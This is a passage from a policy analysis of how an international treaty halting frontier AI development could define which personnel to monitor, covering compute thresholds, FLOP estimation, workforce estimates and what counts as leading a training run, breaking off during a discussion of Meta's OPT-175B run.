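# Measuring experience thresholds for frontier AI personnel, such as having led a frontier-scale training run

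## What an experience threshold would do in an AI agreement

Several researchers have proposed an international agreement to halt or limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No such agreement exists yet. If governments signed one, each would want to know whether the others were complying. The body or state that checks this is the *verifier*. A verifier can count computer chips and inspect data centres, but it also has reason to monitor people, because a government that wanted to restart the prohibited work in secret would need staff who knew how to do it, and few engineers do. The verifier cannot monitor every programmer, so it needs a rule for choosing whom to monitor.

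An *experience threshold* is a rule that covers people because of work they have already done, at or above a stated level, such as leading the training of a very large AI model. Anyone who meets the threshold is a *covered person*, whom a state must declare to the verifier or allow the verifier to monitor. The rule is attractive because past work is a matter of fact, while talent and intentions are hard to observe. However, it is difficult to decide which facts about a person's work should count.

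Some of the people such a rule might cover have asked for international action. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement does not call for a pause.

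### Training runs, and why chips are not enough

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. A *training run* is a computation that sets or changes the parameters. *Pretraining* is the first large-scale training, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a huge body of text and other data well. *Post-training* then shapes the model's behaviour. It includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters according to the scores the model's attempts at a task receive.

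Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations or *FLOP*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Together, these chips cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. At the same speed, they would need about two centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass that size was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

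A verifier who watched only chips, and not people, might spot big training runs, which need many chips, but could miss research into better methods, which get more capability out of the same number of operations. Much of that research is small in scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to spot, but by then it might have made a good deal of progress.

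Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists ways that innovations could spread, including researchers moving from laboratories with a lot of computing power to laboratories with less. A verifier that tracked only hardware would miss these moves.

### What the existing proposals say about people

Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains the main provisions on personnel. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the prohibited areas and to punish violations. A division of the treaty's technical body would develop ways to check compliance internationally. The three proposed methods are interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment status, and placing auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, possibly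 with the researcher's home state observing. Under an online version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, the verifier would also monitor researchers' whereabouts.

The interviews and employment monitoring would apply to people who "previously worked" in restricted research and to people now working in adjacent areas. The text sets no minimum project size, level of responsibility or length of service, and it does not specify whether a person's status ever expires. The first group would therefore include both an intern who spent a summer on training methods in 2023 and the person who directed a company's flagship training run.

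The article's breadth matters because the commentary defends it by pointing to the small number of top AI researchers, which Scher and colleagues argue might make it feasible for states to track a large share of them. But the article covers far more people than top researchers. Restricted research in the draft includes designing and manufacturing better AI chips, and the companies most relevant to that work employ around a million people, though perhaps only a few thousand of them are crucial researchers. The commentary treats monitoring semiconductor staff as optional, for states willing to pay for it, but the article as written makes no such exception.

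Scher, writing the following year, uses a different category, high-risk researchers, for people who are relatively likely to carry out prohibited research that matters, for instance because their lawful work resembles it or because they have "relevant expertise and resources". The category depends on a prediction of what someone might do, and a person's history is only one input to that prediction. The paper surveys 28 possible mechanisms but deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would prohibit, and it also sets no level of expertise. A negotiator would have to set one, because being classed as high-risk could have serious consequences for the individual. Scher expects that high-risk individuals would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Possible measures include software on their work devices overseen by inspectors, advance review of their research plans and,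 at the strictest, work in secured rooms without personal devices.

Neither proposal specifies how much experience is enough, and existing law offers little guidance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's personnel, but that right depends on where people work now. The US Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had "expertise" in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, or who were working on defence projects in those fields. The wording Scher and colleagues quote does not specify how to measure expertise.

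South Korea comes closer. Under its *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), a committee under the prime minister designates "specialized personnel" in technologies that the state considers strategic. The clause assigning this task does not specify what experience qualifies someone. Asia Economy describes a consent-based system in which the government gets companies and applicants to agree to restrictions on work overseas. Kwon's *'Core Technology' Companies Face Tougher Overseas Sales* reported an earlier plan for a government-run database of core personnel. These measures aim to keep companies' secrets in the country, not to help a foreign verifier check on the companies. No known treaty or statute sets a measured test of experience in AI development.

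### How many people are at stake

A threshold that covers 200 people is a very different undertaking from one that covers 200,000, and the published estimates allow for either. Two of them come from interviews by the journalist Alex Heath. *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025) includes an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, and *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (The Verge, 2024) includes one with Naveen Rao, then vice-president of AI at the software company Databricks. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports a much larger figure from OpenAI's chief executive. The largest comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates how many people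 in the United States build AI systems.

| Estimate | People included | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | Those Luan would trust with a very large computing budget to train a frontier model | Heath, August 2025 |
| Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | The Verge, December 2024 |
| About 5,000 | Technical staff of the top AI companies | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
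| Thousands or tens of thousands | Researchers relevant to frontier AI development | Scher, June 2026 |
| Tens or hundreds of thousands | People capable of this kind of work, whether or not they have done it | Ma, August 2025 |
| About 519,000 | US workers who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, for March 2026 |

The small estimates come closest to counting the people an experience threshold is meant to identify, but they are also the least reliable. Luan was giving a personal judgement about whom to trust. He thought another 500 or so people would be extremely valuable contributors, and put the total below 1,000. Rao's figure is weaker still. Heath, the interviewer, asked whether the number of researchers who could build a new frontier model was under 1,000, and Rao answered "Yeah". Rao offered no count to support the figure, which is now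 two years old.

The estimates are less independent than a table makes them look. Scher and colleagues say that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, and they cite Luan's interview as evidence. They reached their own figure of 5,000 by adding up the contributors named in several companies' publications, then rounding up for companies that name too few or none. Scher takes the later range from the same work. Agreement among these numbers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate counts would be.

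To produce the CSET figure, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to identify AI development jobs from the text of job advertisements. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements that qualified by the number of people employed, then added up the results. This assumes that the mix of jobs advertised resembles the mix of jobs people hold, which nobody has tested directly for AI roles. But the total is so large mainly because the definition is broad. It includes people who build applications on top of existing models, and project managers who contribute directly to technical work. The most common occupations in the result are data scientist and data engineer. Someone who adapts a small model for a bank would count, but would be of little use to a secret frontier project.

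The same report contains the best evidence that differing definitions cause the spread. CSET used to identify AI workers by occupation alone. That definition, applied to current US employment, gives nearly 28 million people, more than fifty times the new estimate for the same country and time. CSET has acknowledged elsewhere that the choice of framework "meaningfully shapes" the result. Measurement error surely adds to the gap between 150 and 519,000, but the estimates should differ even without it because they count different things.

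Altman's estimate also differs in that it concerns potential, some of which a list of frontier employees would miss. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) screened 2,121 organisations, found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, and estimated that 1,121 of those firms' roughly 3.27 million employees were highly technical machine-learning researchers (80% interval 252 to 3,165). Eight firms were invited to a work trial, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work. This doesn't show that they could train a frontier model, but it suggests that serious skill exists outside the famous laboratories.

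### Four parts of a threshold

Suppose a treaty required states to declare anyone who had led a training run of at least 10^25 FLOP in the past five years, as shown by the employer's records. Like any experience threshold, this rule has to specify which runs count, what role the person must have held, how recently they held it, and what counts as proof. Measuring these separately helps, because a rule can be exact about one and vague about another.

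The qualifying work is a training run. A treaty could set the required size in FLOP or relative to the largest runs of the period, and it would have to specify whether post-training counts as well as pretraining. A verifier could in principle check whether a run qualifies without identifying anyone involved.

Specifying a role means identifying individuals and what each did on the run, which is hard because the work is so interdependent. Luan told Heath that training a model does not divide up as ordinary software does. The people responsible for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for making the model run fast all affect one another's results, sometimes unpredictably, because the whole team delivers a single set of parameters. Rao told The Verge that scaling up a model also takes people who can build infrastructure, whom he distinguished from AI talent. A rule written with star researchers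 in mind could leave out engineers who were essential to the run.

A time requirement could refer to how long a person did the work or how long ago they stopped, and the two are easy to confuse. Luan remarked that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, so requiring five years' service would miss them. Without a limit on how long ago the work ended, the list of people covered can only grow, and it will fill up with people whose knowledge is out of date.

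A threshold also requires proof that the person did the work. Job titles are a poor guide. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found that 94% of advertisements for machine-learning engineers described AI development, but only 52% of those for data scientists did, so their classifier reads the duties as well as the title. *How much technical talent is there?* describes résumés as an inherently noisy signal of competence. Two governments might agree that a training run took place and how large it was, but still have no record of who led it that both accept.

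### Wrongly covered and wrongly missed

An experience threshold can produce two kinds of error. *False inclusion* means covering a person who lacks the capability the rule is meant to track, such as someone who led a large run but could not do it again. *False exclusion* means missing a person who has that capability, such as a gifted engineer who has never held the required senior post. Both errors are defined by what the person can do, so even perfect records of experience would not remove them.

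Any rule that looks for a small group inside a large one risks covering many people outside that group. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita tested the CSET classifier on 108 job advertisements that they had labelled by hand, 45 of which were for AI development jobs. Their reported scores imply that it found 43 of the 45 and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63, which is accurate enough for estimating a workforce. Now suppose that 150 of 5,000 technical staff could lead a frontier run, and that a rule for finding them made mistakes at the same rates. It would correctly identify about 143 of them but wrongly cover about 540 others. Nearly four in five of the people covered would be false inclusions, because so few of the staff could lead a run. These numbers are only an illustration, since a classifier of job advertisements does not test who can train a model.

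Those 540 people might have to explain their work to foreign officials and report every change of job, and Scher warns that verification measures without adequate safeguards could be used for political repression and excessive surveillance. Monitoring each of them would also take up inspectors' time. The 7 missed people could join a secret project without the verifier noticing, and since no list of people can be shown to be complete, the verifier would not know how many it had missed.

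How much it matters if a threshold misses someone depends on who that person is. Luan told Heath that the 500 contributors were valuable to an effort that already had a critical mass of the 150. If he is right, a rule that caught nearly all of the 150 and few of the 500 would still make a secret project hard to staff. But he also said that newcomers, including physicists and people from quantitative finance, become useful very fast when they work beside a couple of colleagues who have learned the lessons of earlier training attempts. If so, missing even two or three experienced leads could be enough to let a secret project train its newcomers.

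## Defining a frontier-scale run by compute

A rule that covers people for leading a large training run has to define "large". Most of the laws and drafts that set a size do so in floating-point operations (FLOP), although FLOP is only a proxy for what governments worry about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit runs by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and operations are relatively easy to count. The difficulty of prediction matters less for a rule about people, because it looks back at runs that have already ended, so someone could test the models. But rival governments would have to agree on the tests, and a failed run leaves no model worth testing. An outsider with the right records can estimate the FLOP of any run, including a failed one.

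### Two ways to estimate a run's size

One estimate starts from the model. Developers cut their training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

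Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which can be far fewer than its total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues report. Counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold.

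The other estimate starts from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. The draft treaty puts the peak speed of an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation performs 10,000 × (7.78 × 10^6) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The same cluster would need about 111 days to train Llama 3 405B.

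Utilisation is usually the least certain number in this calculation. At 30%, the 90-day run comes to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it comes to 3.8 × 10^25. The number format matters too, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers it would take about two weeks. Their draft counts the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

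The two estimates use different evidence, so a verifier can check one against the other. Suppose a company declares a run the size of Llama 3 405B, but its data centre records show 10,000 H100s training for 200 days at 40% utilisation. The hardware performed about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the declared run accounts for only 3.8 × 10^25. The rest could be experiments, restarts after crashes or an undeclared second run. The verifier would have good reason to ask the company about the difference, but could not tell from either estimate who was in charge.

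### The fixed lines now on offer

Besides its thresholds at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, mainly to stop people from substantially improving models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expect AI to become dangerous only above that size with current methods, and because they wanted a margin in case methods improve. The 10^24 threshold is slightly below the size of near-frontier runs in August 2025.

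Legislators have chosen higher thresholds. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses 10^26. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also uses 10^26. So does a 2025 congressional bill for testing advanced systems at the Department of Energy, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

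| Line (FLOP) | Rule | What goes into the count |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Any process that optimises parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| 10^23 | Ban on larger post-training runs, in the same draft | The post-training run |
| 10^24 | Ban on larger training runs, in the same draft | As for 10^22 |
| 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, in the EU AI Act | Pretraining, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning before release |
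| 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model, in California's SB 53 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| 10^26 | Definition of a frontier model, in the House bill as introduced | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications |

None of these compute thresholds was designed to identify people with rare ability, and some would do it badly. Anyone with sixteen H100s could pass 10^22 operations in a week. That is a sensible threshold for starting to ask about a run's purpose, but passing it doesn't show rare ability.

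Some bills use criteria other than FLOP. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, provided the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The cost threshold is therefore close to the other American thresholds, but its FLOP equivalent depends on whose prices the verifier uses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, including the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal centre require companies to set and keep to limits on the inputs to frontier development, of which compute is an obvious one.

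### How many runs are above each line

By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP. It considered 156 of them notable, for instance because they were highly cited or expensive. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80, and its median projection for 2030 was 235.

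If a treaty recognised ten leads for each run, and nobody had led more than one, a 10^23 line would have covered roughly 3,200 people in 2025 and a 10^24 line between 500 and 1,000. At 10^26, thirty models would give 300. The real totals would be lower because teams at the large companies often train one model after another. Even so, only the 10^26 line would produce a list close in size to the group of under 150 people that David Luan described.

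Published counts also leave out runs that would matter for a personnel rule. Epoch AI's data cover only publicly known models, so secret or abandoned runs do not appear, and there is a delay between training and release. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. That is reasonable for counting models, but different people may have led V3's training and R1's post-training.

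The size of the largest run is uncertain because the companies that know it seldom publish it. The largest known runs of late 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would put it above 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, though this figure is extrapolated from a trend.

### Lines set relative to the largest runs

A treaty could define a frontier-scale run by comparison with other runs instead of by a fixed number, for example as one of the ten largest runs to date, or as any run within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch AI uses something close to the second definition in its forecasts, counting a model as near the frontier if its training took more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The median year since 2010 had three such models, and Epoch AI forecasts eleven for 2030.

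Under the top-ten rule, the verifier knows in advance how many runs to expect and can plan for them. However, one company could train five slightly different models, take half the places on the list and push a rival's staff off it. The factor-of-ten rule avoids this problem because it covers every run close to the frontier, however many there are. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cut-off is 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3 405B just misses it. But when Meta released that model in July 2024, no known model had passed 10^26, so it was well within a factor of ten of the largest.

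Both rules require the verifier to know the size of other people's runs. An engineer who led a 6 × 10^25 FLOP run would not know whether she was covered until someone had estimated the size of the largest run. If that estimate were too low by half, the cut-off would be too low by half, and the rule would wrongly cover everyone whose run fell between the mistaken cut-off and the correct one. With a fixed line, a mistake about one run affects only the people who worked on it.

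A halt would also change how a relative threshold works. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, the ten largest runs to date stay the same during the halt, so a threshold based on them becomes fixed. That might suit the negotiators, since the list would be short and final. But if the treaty instead compared runs with the largest of the past year, the comparison group would consist of permitted runs below 10^24 FLOP. The rule would then start to cover people for work the agreement allows and stop covering those who trained the real frontier models.

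### How a fixed line drifts

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and Scher and colleagues both use an estimate that the requirement falls about threefold a year. After *t* years, then:

FLOP needed = original FLOP ÷ 3^*t*

If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and about 4 × 10^23 after five. If efficiency only doubled each year, the two-year figure would be 2.5 × 10^25, and if it rose fivefold, 4 × 10^24. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

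A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude someone who leads a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run in 2027, even though that run may produce a more capable model than a 10^26 FLOP run did in 2025. The largest runs also keep growing, and as companies buy more chips, 10^26 FLOP becomes routine and the threshold covers more and more people whose work is no longer close to the frontier. No single number can fix both problems, because the first requires a lower threshold and the second a higher one.

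Existing texts differ on how the threshold could change. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would have an official review it at least every two years and account for efficiency gains, but the official could only raise it. That limit suits the aim of sparing smaller companies from regulation, but not the needs of a verifier worried about what people can now do with less compute. Under the 2025 bill that Biometric Update describes, the threshold could change only with Congress's approval. The draft treaty allows changes in either direction. In urgent cases, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need approval from a council initially made up of the United States and China.

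A threshold set in dollars rises in FLOP as compute gets cheaper, without anyone having to approve the change. Barnett cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much training compute each year, so a $100 million threshold would rise by about 69% in FLOP over two years. This accounts for cheaper chips but makes the first problem worse, because the capability that $100 million can buy rises much faster than the FLOP does.

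*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date and be hard to update. It also points out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, which a training compute total doesn't include. It proposes regulating large developers instead. The House bill partly takes this approach. Under the bill, a "very large" developer must have trained or started to train a frontier model and, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

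A personnel rule could work the same way and cover the technical leaders of any developer that spends enough, whatever the size of their own runs. It would not need a new FLOP threshold every year, but it would include people who have never worked on a large run. Spending would be a better measure than revenue, because a revenue test would miss a state laboratory, which sells nothing and is where a government might put a secret project.

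The threefold figure applies when thousands of researchers are free to look for better methods. A treaty that effectively banned that research would slow the drift, so a fixed compute threshold would stay useful for longer. If some of the research continued despite the ban, the threshold would go out of date at a rate that the verifier could not easily measure.

### Which year's line applies to a person

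A person's status has to last for years while the compute threshold changes. Suppose an engineer led a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, when the threshold was 10^25, and the treaty's technical body later raised it to 10^26. She is a covered person under the threshold that applied at the time of the run, but not under today's.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would apply a new compute threshold only to obligations that arise after the threshold takes effect, at least 180 days after publication. This rule is clear enough for a company that must report on its next model, but it does not settle the engineer's case, because her ongoing duty to report job changes is based on something she did in 2024.

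Judging old runs by today's threshold works especially badly when the threshold is a fraction of the largest run's compute. If that compute grows 4.6-fold a year, a run that was once the largest in the world falls below a tenth of the new largest after about eighteen months. The person who led it would then no longer qualify, even though she would still know how to train a model and might be just the person a secret project wanted.

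It seems better to judge each run by the threshold in force when it ended, and to decide separately when a person's status lapses. The treaty could publish the threshold for each past year so that people can check whether an old run counts. A lapse after, say, five years would keep the list from growing forever. It would also reflect gains in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train will take 1/243 of that five years later. By then, far more people will have worked at the necessary scale, so any one veteran will matter less.

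That argument fails under a successful halt. If nobody trains larger models and methods stop improving, the people who worked on the last big runs remain the most experienced in the world, and nobody new joins them. Time during the halt should then count less, or not at all, toward the expiry of their status. This is uncomfortable, because people could stay on the list for decades for a project they finished when it was legal.

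### Runs that do not fit the definition

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning can go into generating the attempts that are then scored. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on a tenth of them, generation takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^23. The total is more than four times the training figure alone, so a treaty has to specify which one it means. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run. Generating attempts is naturally part of that process, but the definition does not mention it.

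It also matters whether a stage's compute total includes the stages before it. SB 53 and the House bill add post-training to the original run, which makes sense for a model because the finished product benefits from both. Applied to people, this method credits someone who led a modest final stage with all the earlier compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, mostly for pretraining V3, so someone who led only the reinforcement learning did not manage a run of that size. A personnel rule could count each stage separately and set a lower threshold for post-training, as the draft treaty does with a limit one-tenth as large. Barnett notes that post-training has generally taken much less compute than pretraining but that this may not last, so the ratio would also need review.

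**Fine-tuning a large model.** Counting cumulative compute is a bigger problem when someone else did the earlier training. Suppose a bank's engineer fine-tunes Llama 3 405B on a billion tokens of financial documents. The job takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table, yet a cumulative count gives 3.8 × 10^25. If that made her a run lead, the list would include many people who have only adapted a downloaded model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B. A third is far too high for a rule about people, since very few post-training efforts on a model of that size would reach it. The draft treaty's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP corresponds to fine-tuning the same model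 on about 41 billion tokens, which is still a substantial project but one that many more teams could manage.

Low FLOP counts mislead most for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one pass over that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating the text with R1 adds about 3 × 10^20. Someone who distilled a model this way would not meet any compute threshold. Yet a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at that size, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 71.5% for R1.

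Epoch AI cautions that distilled models may do better on tests than in general use, and doubts that distillation can fully replace reinforcement learning in building broad reasoning ability. Distillation also requires a strong existing model and, in this case, an existing base model. A secret project could use a distillation expert to catch up with little compute, but would need other people to surpass existing models. Adding the teacher model's compute would not fix the measure, because anyone who trained a small model on a frontier model's outputs would then appear to have led a frontier run.

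An abandoned training run may still have taught its leaders a great deal, even if it never led to a public model. SB 53 covers a developer that has started to train a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold, and the House bill also includes developers that have "initiated" such training. This stops companies from delaying compliance until a run is nearly finished, but intended compute is a poor test of a person's experience. If a company planned a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and stopped after a day, its leaders learned little from it. If it stopped at 1.5 × 10^26 because the model disappointed, they learned almost everything, including which mistakes to avoid. Counting the operations actually performed, whether or not a model was released, separates the two cases, but the verifier would then need records of unannounced work. Epoch AI refers to reports that Meta discussed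 abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth as an open model. If a company in that position never releases the model in any form, a list based on releases would miss the people who trained it.

**Split runs.** A developer could divide one project of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into three runs of 4 × 10^25, each continuing from the parameters that the previous one produced. If the threshold is 10^26 and each run is counted separately, nobody on the project has led a frontier-scale run. A rule can prevent this by adding up successive runs by the same developer, or under the same people's direction, and leaving out anything inherited from outside. Adding up all training on the same parameters would conflict with the remedy for fine-tuning, which was to ignore earlier work. Developers could still get around the rule by training several models separately and distilling them into one. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses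 a related trick by including large searches over training settings in its definition of a training run, so that a company could not escape the count by calling a thousand small runs a search. Its ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, however, applies to "any post-training run", so two runs of 9 × 10^22 would each be legal unless the technical body decided to add them up.

### The work that large runs leave out

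A perfect definition of a large run would still describe only part of what frontier developers do. According to Epoch AI, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, not to the final training runs of released models. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than their American rivals, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

A company might use 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, with 4 × 10^25 for its main run and the rest for 1,600 experiments of 10^23 each. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP per run would cover the leaders of the main run but not the people who directed the other four-fifths of the compute. Yet the company used those experiments to work out which design, data and settings to use. A researcher who had run a hundred of them might be at least as useful to a secret project as someone who had supervised the final run, especially if the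 project had not yet settled on a method. A treaty could instead count all the training compute a person directed over a year, so that a hundred such experiments would reach 10^25. That would cover the experimenters, but also research managers who approve large budgets and do no technical work.

Some of the most important work used very little compute. In the analysis that Scher cites of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining and estimated from the original papers how much compute each took. A cap at the total compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would limiting researchers to eight H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. That is 250 times below the lowest threshold in the draft treaty and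 2.5 million times below the American thresholds, so no existing or proposed compute threshold would have identified the inventors of the transformer by that work.

Barnett's figures probably understate the compute the research used. They come from published papers on ideas that succeeded, so they leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. They also exclude post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But researchers who knew they had less compute could have used it more carefully, so the research may have needed less than it used.

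The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Barnett found that, among innovations that took a measurable amount, the total per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would then begin to include the people who develop typical new methods, if it counted all the experiments for one idea together, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still exclude nearly all of them.

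These findings weaken a rule based on large runs, but it still has some use. A secret project would need people who can make a big run succeed, and a compute threshold is a reasonable way to start looking for them. It is a bad way to look for people who invent new methods. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took a negligible number of operations. One of them, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips called ZeRO, needed hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s, but only for brief tests, so its inventors could have done that work without completing a training run.

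## Deciding what counts as leading a run

A verifier can use a compute threshold to identify which runs matter, but hundreds of people may have worked on each one. The treaty therefore has to define a *run lead*, a person who had decisive technical responsibility for a training run. "Decisive" could describe the executive who approved the run, the researcher who chose its design or the engineer who restarted it after a failure. These might be the same person in a team of five, but they are usually different people in a large company, where the work takes so long that some of them may leave before it ends.

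Companies seldom publish who decided what. Meta released an unusually full record for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model that it trained from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, training took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the on-call engineers' logbook fills 114 pages. The run was less than a thousandth the size of the largest known runs of late 2025 and would fall far below the American and European thresholds, but teams on much bigger runs face the same kinds of decisions.

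### One run from planning to the last step

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a talk about the project by Susan Zhang, one of its engineers. The project started with a fixed budget of five engineers, about 1,000 chips and three months. The team calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption, which left about two months to design and tune the model. A manager at Meta must have agreed to this budget, which limited how large the model could be. The engineers then made most of the technical choices.

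Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they based the architecture largely on the published settings of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They also had no time for extensive tuning. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes that draw on the logbook, adds that settings that worked on small models did not always work on the large one.

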